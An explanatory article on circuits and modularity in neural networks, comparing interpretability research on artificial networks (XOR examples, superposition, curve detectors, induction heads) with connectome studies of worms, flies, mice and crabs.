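# Circuits and Modularity in Neural Networks: How Wiring Produces Function in Brains and Machines

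## Circuits, modules and the terms needed to discuss them

A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them, and it turns inputs into outputs by passing signals along those connections. In a brain, the units are nerve cells and the connections are synapses, junctions at which one cell excites or inhibits another. In an artificial network, the units are small calculations and the connections are numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Neither evolution nor training produces a description of what each part does, so neuroscientists have to work that out for brains, and interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks arrive at their outputs, do the same for machines.

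Both groups describe their findings in terms of circuits and modules. A circuit is a set of connected components of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. "Module" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean a part of a network whose components interact more with each other than with the rest of the network, or a part that serves one function and not others. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how these ideas differ.

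### Units, layers and a network with two outputs

An artificial unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function to produce its activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simplest such function and perhaps the most common. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and in a feedforward network each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function, however many layers it had.

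Exclusive or (XOR) is the usual demonstration. XOR equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, whereas AND equals 1 only when both are. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A linear model fitted to the four cases does no better than to answer 0.5 every time. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, solve the problem with two hidden units:

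h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

XOR output = h1 − 2·h2

A second output that simply copies h2 gives AND as well.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | XOR output (h1 − 2·h2) | AND output (h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With both inputs off, the sum inside h2 is −1, the ReLU sets it to 0, and both outputs are 0. With one input on, h1 rises to 1 while the sum inside h2 only reaches 0, so XOR is 1 and AND is 0. The hidden layer makes the problem solvable by giving the two single-input cases, which need the same answer, identical hidden values. With both inputs on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and the weight of −2 on h2 cancels h1, so XOR is 0. Goodfellow and his co-authors picked these weights by hand and warn that training would not usually find such clean integers, so circuits in trained networks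 are messier.

### What removing a part reveals

Ablation means removing or silencing a component to see what stops working; the equivalent in a brain is a lesion. Setting h1 to 0 turns the XOR output into −2·h2, which is 0, 0, 0, −2 down the rows of the table and wrong on three of them. The AND output doesn't use h1, so it stays correct. Setting h2 to 0 instead leaves the XOR output equal to h1, or 0, 1, 1, 2, and the AND output stuck at 0. Both functions now fail, but only when both inputs are on, so a tester who never tried that case would find no damage.

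Losing h1 therefore breaks XOR and spares AND, but losing h2 does not do the reverse. This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require that damage to another part impair AND and spare XOR. Whether the network shows one depends on which components the experimenter can reach. Cutting only the connection from h2 to the AND output would impair AND alone, but an experimenter who could only remove whole hidden units would never see this.

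The network contains an XOR circuit, which uses both hidden units, and an AND circuit, which uses only h2 and so lies wholly inside the XOR circuit. Each counts as a circuit because it carries out an identifiable computation. Functional modularity also requires that some damage can disrupt one function while sparing the other, and that different damage can do the reverse. This network is not functionally modular at the level of hidden units, because damage to h2 that disrupts AND also disrupts XOR.

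It would be easy to supply. Give AND a hidden unit of its own, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which duplicates h2. Removing h3 now breaks only AND, and removing h1 or h2 breaks only XOR. The outputs are the same as before on every input, so no test of intact behaviour could tell the modular version from the original. The price is one extra unit. (Double dissociation has limits of its own as evidence, which research on brain damage brought out.)

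Structural modularity depends only on the wiring. A network has it when its units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The original network has eight possible connections, four from inputs to hidden units and four from hidden units to outputs. Seven of them exist, and they show no visible grouping. The network also lacks weight sparsity, the condition in which most weights are exactly zero. Structural modularity can also occur without functional modularity. Two densely wired groups with a few links between them might handle successive stages of every task, so damage to either group would make every task fail. Researchers need a wiring map to judge structural modularity, and some record of what fails when parts fail to judge functional modularity. For a nervous system, the wiring map is a connectome, which shows the neurons and the synapses between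 them.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. In the same network, overwriting h2 during a run on (1,0) with its value from (1,1) changes the AND output from 0 to 1, as turning on the second input would. The XOR output falls from 1 to −1, a value the intact network never produces; it reaches 0, the correct output for (1,1), only if h1 is copied too. Faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed circuit, run without the rest of the model, reproduces the model's behaviour. Here h2 alone is perfectly faithful for AND, while h1 alone matches the network's XOR output on three of the four inputs.

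### Older ideas of a module

The classic statement of the structural idea is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon was looking for properties common to organisms, firms and physical systems, and he proposed that many such systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that they divide into subsystems whose interactions with each other are "weak, but not negligible". So over short periods each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

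Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, fairly good walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after some hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Between those two times, one temperature per room describes the building adequately. Simon wrote the heat flows as a matrix with large numbers in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and no number outside the blocks larger than some small value ε. If connection strengths replace the heat flows, the matrix describes structural modularity. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, because fewer systems qualify as modular when ε is set lower.

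Simon also offered a reason to expect such systems. In his example, a watch has 1,000 parts, an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the watchmaker is interrupted, and the chance of interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. A watchmaker who builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts will finish about 4,000 times faster than one who builds the watch in one go. Simon did not intend the figure as a serious estimate for biology, and the argument does not transfer directly to artificial networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and no half-built assembly falls apart. He also made a point more relevant to brains: in most physical systems, parts that interact strongly are close together, but nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Location is therefore a weaker guide to which parts belong together.

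The philosopher Jerry Fodor meant something different by a module. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he was describing psychological systems, such as those for perceiving speech or visual shape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* sets out the nine features he gave them:

- they deal with one domain of input
- they operate whether or not one wants them to
- the rest of the mind has little access to their inner workings
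- they are fast
- they are informationally encapsulated, meaning that they cannot draw on what the person knows elsewhere
- their outputs are "shallow", or simple
- they have a fixed neural architecture
- they break down in characteristic ways
- they develop at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of encapsulation, because the two lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they match. Fodor did not think reasoning and planning were modular. Later theorists have disagreed about his list of a module's features, with some treating encapsulation as essential and others dropping it.

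Simon's criterion does not depend on what a part does, and it applies as readily to a gas as to a mind. Fodor's features mostly concern what a system does and what information reaches it, and only fixed neural architecture concerns wiring. Functional modularity, as defined above, is closer to Fodor's concept but much weaker. It includes his point about characteristic breakdowns but leaves open whether the part is fast, innate or encapsulated.

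### Features and circuits in machine learning

Neuroscientists had long spoken of circuits when the word acquired its present sense in machine learning through Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1. The essay makes three claims:

- **Features.** Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
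- **Circuits.** Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In a layer of two neurons, every pattern of activity is a point on a plane, and a direction is an arrow on that plane, which may run along one neuron's axis or between the two axes. The essay defines a circuit as a subgraph made up of some features and the weighted edges between them. Any few connected features would fit that definition, but a circuit is worth reporting when it also performs an identifiable computation, as the essay's examples do.

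Olah and colleagues called the claims deliberately speculative and modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong. They based their first two claims on thousands of hours spent examining individual neurons and on a test that could fail, which was whether someone who understood a circuit could predict the effect of editing its weights. Their evidence for universality was weaker. They had found two families of low-level visual features that recurred in several network designs, and they described this evidence as anecdotal. If universality is false, researchers could still study circuits but might have to start over with each important model.

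### The parts of a transformer

Most later work on circuits concerns language models, which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. The model uses the final sum to score each possible next token.

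Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate, each adding to the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. An MLP layer is an ordinary hidden layer of neurons that works on each token separately. It takes in the token's stream, computes activations, and adds the result back.

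A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore refer to subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activations that need not line up with individual neurons. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use the same stream without interacting if they use different subspaces. Different functions might also use separate subspaces even when they share neurons, and ablation experiments can test this.

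Space in the residual stream is scarce because a single MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and a large model has dozens of these layers.

### Superposition and mixed selectivity

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, or dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. This is superposition. The smallest case fits two features, f1 and f2, into one number:

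h = f1 − f2

Two ReLU units then recover the features, the first by computing ReLU(h) and the second by computing ReLU(−h). Recovery is exact when only one feature is present. If f1 is 0.8 and f2 is absent, h is 0.8 and the units return 0.8 and 0. If f2 is 0.6 and f1 is absent, h is −0.6 and the units return 0 and 0.6. If both features are present at those strengths, h is 0.2 and the units return 0.2 and 0, so f1 is underestimated and f2 is missed. How much this interference matters depends on how often the features occur together. If they occur independently, they appear together in a quarter of inputs when each is present in half, but in only one in ten thousand when each is present in one in a hundred.

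Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn such arrangements without being designed to. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When a network had five features to store in two dimensions and the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. In a related set-up, some of these formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, as in the example above. A purely linear version never did this. The paper leaves open how far the results apply to real models.

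*Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This saves neurons, and it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

A neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers also call this polysemanticity, and their best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is one explanation for mixed selectivity, but mixed selectivity can also occur without it. For example, if a layer of two neurons represents two features along the directions (1,1) and (1,−1), each neuron responds to both features.

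Suppose, though, that two neurons, n1 and n2, have to represent three features. A cat switches on n1, a car switches on n2, and a boat switches on both. A later layer can detect cats with ReLU(n1 − n2), cars with ReLU(n2 − n1) and boats with ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1), which is the AND unit again. This fails when a cat and a car appear in the same picture, because together they register as a boat. If n1 is ablated, cats are no longer detected, boats register as cars, and cars are unaffected. So n1 has no single, simple function, although each feature has a definite direction in the space of the two neurons' activations.

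Connections are hard to interpret for the same reason. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Switching from neurons to features does not completely remove the difficulty. In the two-feature example, f2 subtracts from f1 only because they share a dimension, even though the features are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such by-product connections as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid these connections. Attribution graphs show features and their estimated influences on each other for one prompt at a time.

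## Circuits read from wiring diagrams of brains

The XOR network was easy to explain because it came with a complete list of its weights. The nearest equivalent for a brain is a connectome, and for decades only one animal had a complete one. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. They photographed thousands of thin slices of the worm under an electron microscope and followed each nerve fibre from one photograph to the next by eye. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. The team found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between two cells.

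Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used such images in 1985 to work out the circuit that moves the worm away from a light touch. The worm backs away when touched near the head and moves forward when touched near the tail. The circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (cells that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. The front receptors have gap junctions with interneurons called AVD, which promote backward movement, and the rear receptors have gap junctions with interneurons called PVC, which promote forward movement. The receptors also make chemical synapses onto interneurons for the opposite direction. Chalfie and colleagues supposed that these synapses were inhibitory, though the images could not show this. If they are, a touch near the head starts a retreat and suppresses forward movement at the same time. To test the pathways, the team killed cells with a laser and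 watched how the worms responded. Responses to rear touches depended on a single pathway, through PVC, but responses to front touches had two, because the worm adds a second one as it matures.

### How a connectome is made and what it omits

Tracing a larger brain by eye would take far too long, so software now does most of it. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of one female fruit fly. They cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick, and photographed every slice with an electron microscope. A program stacked the images into a three-dimensional volume, and neural networks assigned the pixels to cells. Such software sometimes merges two neurons into one or splits one into pieces, and 155 proofreaders spent about 38.6 person-years correcting these errors. Other networks located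 the synapses. About 87% of the synapses they marked were real, and they missed about 22% of those that existed.

Two years earlier, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) had presented the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. An earlier map of a fly larva had about 3,000 neurons. Software had detected about 130 million synapses in the adult brain, but only 45% of the receiving ends belonged to a proofread neuron. Most of the rest were on thin twigs that nobody had reattached. The map is therefore much more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones. Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues counted only connections with at least five. If errors are independent, occasional ones should not create or erase a connection of that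 size. Strong connections also largely matched those in an earlier partial map of a different fly.

Even a perfect map of this kind would lack much of what determines how a circuit behaves. The number of synapses between two cells only approximates the strength of their connection. Whether the connection excites or inhibits must also be inferred. Software predicts from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, and Dorkenwald and colleagues assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. Their images do not resolve gap junctions, so a map of the worm made in the same way would have missed the main route of the touch response. A connectome also does not show how quickly each cell responds, how much input makes it fire, or how neuromodulators act on the circuit. Neuromodulators are substances that change how neurons and synapses behave, often at some distance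 from the cell that releases them.

### Newer maps of flies and mice

Bates and colleagues used a wiring diagram that joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, to trace pathways from sense organs to muscles. They estimated that the strongest influences on motor neurons and hormone-releasing cells usually come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, so the nervous system contains many local feedback loops. Neurons that run between the brain and cord link these loops, and they sorted these neurons into modules associated with behaviours such as escape, feeding and walking. They calculated the influences by passing signals through a linear model of the wiring rather than by recording activity, so the modules are hypotheses about function.

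Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, did the same for a male fly, mapping over 166,000 neurons. The map lets researchers compare the sexes at the level of synapses. According to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from one of the laboratories involved, just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form between the sexes, but 12% are wired differently.

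No comparable map exists for a whole mouse brain. The largest so far, from the MICrONS project, covers a piece of one mouse's visual cortex roughly a millimetre across. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes this electron-microscope reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The map is distinctive because the researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to. The companion study *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas.

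### The fly's heading compass

A fly keeps track of the direction it is facing, and can do so for a while in the dark by registering its own turns. Theorists had proposed a mechanism for this long before anyone had mapped the wiring. In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues modelled head-direction cells in rats, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular way. Their model arranges the cells in a ring, ordered by preferred direction. Cells excite their neighbours and inhibit cells further away, so activity gathers into a single "bump" whose position represents the heading. Additional cells, active during turns, have connections shifted to one side and push the bump around the ring. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor.

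A made-up ring of eight cells shows why this works. Each cell is either on or off. A cell's input is 2 for every active cell among itself and its two neighbours, minus 1 for every active cell anywhere on the ring. The cell is on at the next step if its input is above zero. During a clockwise turn, every active cell also adds 2 to the input of the next cell clockwise. The table starts with cells 3, 4 and 5 on.

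| Input to cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Cells on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turn | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Turn, first step | −3 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Turn, second step | −4 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 4, 5, 6 |

When the fly isn't turning, the bump sustains itself wherever it is on the ring, and this is how the network stores the fly's heading. During a turn, the shifted connections first switch on cell 6, ahead of the bump. Four active cells produce more inhibition than three, so cell 3, at the back, switches off. The broad inhibition also keeps a second bump from lasting. If cell 8 came on by accident while the fly was walking straight, the extra inhibition would leave only cell 4 active at the next step, and the original bump would regrow from there.

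In the fly, the ring is a physical structure, the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body. Cells called EPG neurons divide it up, and in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded a bump of activity in them that rotated as the fly turned, even in darkness. EPG neurons excite PEN neurons in a second structure, the protocerebral bridge. The PEN neurons project back to the ring, but those in one half of the bridge connect slightly clockwise of where the signal came from, and those in the other half slightly anticlockwise. They also receive signals about turning. The two halves are equally active when the fly walks straight, but a turn makes one more active than the other, which moves the bump. Other cells, including Δ7 neurons, supply the broad inhibition.

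Theorists had predicted the single bump, the broad inhibition and the shifted connections, and experiments had supported all three before a detailed connectome of this region existed. In 2017, for example, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate cells elsewhere on the ring, and the existing bump disappeared as a new one formed. Electron-microscope studies by Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues in 2020 and Brad Hulse and colleagues in 2021 then confirmed that the cells synapse onto each other in the pattern the theory requires, rather than merely having branches in the same places. Unlike the simplest models, the wiring has more excitatory loops than a ring attractor needs, and the inhibition from Δ7 cells is graded, with the strongest inhibition between opposite headings.

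The compass is the best example of a circuit whose wiring explains its function, but researchers knew what the circuit did before they read the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried the harder task of starting from the wiring. He used connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six little-studied cell types detect the local orientation of shapes. He left others to test this by recording from the cells.

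### Predicting activity from wiring

Simulation can make such predictions for many cells at once. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, that copies the wiring of the fly's motion-vision pathways. They used synapse counts to set the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, and data on transmitters and receptors to determine whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory. This left 734 unknown numbers: a response time and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

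They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best at the task with results from 26 earlier studies. Cells in early vision tend to prefer either brightening or darkening, and the median prediction across the networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference has been established by experiment. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as detectors of motion in particular directions. Both the wiring and the training mattered. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for light or dark but did badly on direction. Networks that were trained but had only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

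The 50 networks reached several different solutions. T4c neurons, which detect upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in one group of networks, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in a third. The upward group was the best at the task, but its average error was less than half a percent below that of the downward group. Mi4 and Mi9, two types of cell that inhibit T4c, swapped their preferences for light and dark between these two groups, so the same wiring supported two opposite mechanisms. Knowing which direction T4c prefers in real flies would be enough to choose between them.

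Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring makes such predictions easier because it leaves fewer connection strengths unknown. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they could check every prediction. For each network, they trained a second one on the same task, giving it the same connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons in the two networks was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

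*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates the fly's central brain, about 127,000 neurons, without any training. Every neuron has the same electrical properties. A neuron fires when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts, and each synapse pushes the voltage up or down by an amount that depends on a single adjustable number. Switching on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons reliably activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthpart. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights among neurons, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 simulations.

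Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions in living flies. In one experiment, they used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, and checked whether the mouthpart extended. It did for 10 of the 11 types predicted to cause extension, and for 4 of the 95 predicted to have no effect. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been 87% accurate. They report that 91% of all 164 tested predictions were correct, or 84% without this experiment. The lower figure is the fairer summary.

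A result on grooming is more informative, because looking only at direct connections would have given the wrong answer. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect, but nobody has tested that explanation in flies. The model got some inhibitory neurons wrong because its cells are silent at rest, which leaves no activity to inhibit. It also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which probably acts by releasing neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulator.

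In a 2025 theoretical paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied whether a wiring diagram is enough to predict neural activity. They treated one simulated network as the "brain" and trained a second with the same connections but unknown properties for individual neurons. When they trained the second network only to perform the same task, its internal activity often differed from the first network's. When they also trained it to match the activity of a small subset of neurons, the activity of the rest usually matched too. A connectome can therefore reduce the number of neurons that need to be recorded, but it seldom makes recording unnecessary. The theory can also be used to identify which neurons are most useful to record.

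### The crab stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, is the best-studied example of what a wiring diagram doesn't determine about a circuit's behavior. Neuroscientists have known its connections for decades. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three phases. First, three pacemaker cells fire a burst together and inhibit the other neurons in the circuit. As the inhibition wears off, the LP neuron fires, followed by the PY neurons, and then the pacemakers fire again.

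In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit with three model cells and seven synapses. They kept the wiring fixed and varied only the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals, and their settings differed widely. The rhythm therefore limits which settings are possible but does not determine a single combination.

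Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that in real animals, too, many of the properties that matter for the rhythm differ two- to sixfold between individuals. The animals all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes disrupt their rhythms and reveal these differences. Two circuits with the same wiring and normal output can therefore respond differently to stress.

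Neuromodulators create the opposite problem, in which a single circuit produces several outputs. Neurons elsewhere in the crab's nervous system release some of them into the ganglion, and others arrive in the blood. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* found that cutting off the supply from those neurons slows the pyloric rhythm and changes the relative timing of its phases. Neuromodulators can also change which neurons work together. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Charlotte Mecsas and Marder showed that one neuropeptide fuses two rhythms in the lobster into a single new one. A connectome would look the same before and after, although two functional circuits have merged.

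The successes in the fly are consistent with this. The crab results concern timing, while Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted which cells would become active and warn that their model may simulate precise timing poorly. Lappalainen and colleagues predicted responses over time, but they used a known task and sparse wiring to narrow the possibilities.

### What wiring alone can establish

A good connectome shows which neurons can affect each other directly through chemical synapses and which can do so only through intermediaries. This is enough to rule out some explanations. For example, if PEN neurons had returned to the ring without a shift, they could not have moved the bump in the way the theory requires. A connectome can also reveal candidate circuits that nobody had thought to look for, and it helps experimenters choose which cells to record or silence first.

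A wiring diagram can't establish that a candidate circuit works as drawn, or even how far a signal travels. Studies that treat the fly connectome as a graph have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could imply that activity spreads across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead modelled the dynamics that the wiring would produce, and found small groups of neurons, each with little effect on the others. Both descriptions are based on wiring, and the paper concludes that choosing between them will require experiments that stimulate neurons and measure how far the effects spread.

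## Circuits read from the weights of artificial networks

An artificial network has few of the gaps that a connectome has. Its weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection, and anyone with a copy can calculate the activity of every unit on any input. But the weights aren't labeled with what each unit responds to, so researchers have to work that out for the units at both ends of a connection before they can explain what the connection does.

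### Curve detectors in an image model

InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that *Zoom In* describes, is convolutional, meaning that it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to a small window at every position in the image. Ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b seemed to respond to curved edges, each neuron to a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them.

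Nick Cammarata and his colleagues drew artificial curves of many angles and radii, the best of which raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated photographs, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next one started. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one neuron had responded to them. Its strong responses almost always came from curves, but its weak responses were more mixed. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation, and the team attributed the rest to subtle curves that the labelling had missed and to misfires on noisy images.

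The researchers could interpret the weights once they knew what the neurons responded to. A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an early curve detector to a later one. If both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for smaller pieces of curve running in the right direction at each point along its own curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The early curve detectors are built from simple line detectors, which depend on edge filters.

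All ten curve detectors use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to match the angle each one detects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this equivariance in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. It means that an explanation of one detector also explains the other nine. The researchers also trained a network whose design forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it also learned curve detectors, and they count this as a successful prediction.

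A harder test of a proposed mechanism is to write the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes hand-written curve neurons that respond much like the trained ones to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest by the researcher Rohin Shah, one author set about 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network. The hand-written neurons were less robust to colours and textures. The test shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but the original neurons may also rely on other mechanisms. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many smaller weights have no known role.

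Later work has changed the description of the detectors more than that of their wiring. None of the ten neurons responds strongly to curves at certain angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched the layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large set. Some features matched known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. The autoencoder split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles mainly into three features, two that each respond to one angle and a leftover one that responds to both. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. These are selected examples, and Gorton describes the work as a very early report.

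Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026) used blocks of directions instead of single ones, and found one block that is active for curves at every angle. As a curve rotates, the activity in this block traces a closed loop. On this account, the neurons and Gorton's features are parts of a single ring-shaped feature, much as the fly's EPG cells divide up a ring of headings. The loop combines several waves. The wave that repeats once per full turn accounts for 59% of the variation, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. The second wave would explain why some curve neurons respond to a curve both upright and upside down. If this account is right, the wiring that Cammarata's team described is real, but individual neurons were not the best units for describing it.

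### How attention heads divide their work

To read an attention head, one has to find out which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In their 2021 framework for transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that two products of weight matrices answer these questions separately. Every head has four matrices, called query (WQ), key (WK), value (WV) and output (WO). If x is the residual stream of the token that receives information and y is the stream of a token it might attend to, then:

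attention score = xᵀ (WQᵀ WK) y

information moved = (WO WV) y

The head converts its scores into proportions that add up to 1, then adds information from each token to x in those proportions. The query-key product therefore determines which tokens a head attends to, and the output-value product determines what information it moves from them. Researchers study these products instead of the four separate matrices because WQ and WK affect the scores only through their product, and WO and WV affect the information moved only through theirs.

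In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, researchers can express both products as grids with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For example, the query-key grid might show that a head attends from "in" to an earlier "keep", and the output-value grid that attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind". Because the two grids are separate, what the head moves from "keep" does not depend on which token receives it. If the same head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must therefore also raise the score of the mistaken "keep … in bay".

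### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the score of "B". A single ordinary head cannot do this for arbitrary tokens, because it can attend to an earlier copy of the current token, the first "A", but the useful information is one position later.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that two-layer models solve the problem with two heads. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. It writes the copy into a separate subspace of the stream, so the token's own identity survives. The induction head in the second layer then compares the current token with these copies. Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada", and suppose that a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0:

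| Token | Copied from the token before | Score for the final "Ada" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| Byron | Ada | 5 | 98% |
| met | Byron | 0 | 0.7% |
| Ada | met | 0 | 0.7% |

A head converts scores into proportions by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, "Byron" receives about 148/151 of the attention. The output-value product then copies the identity of "Byron", not the "Ada" copied there earlier, which raises the model's score for "Byron" as the next token.

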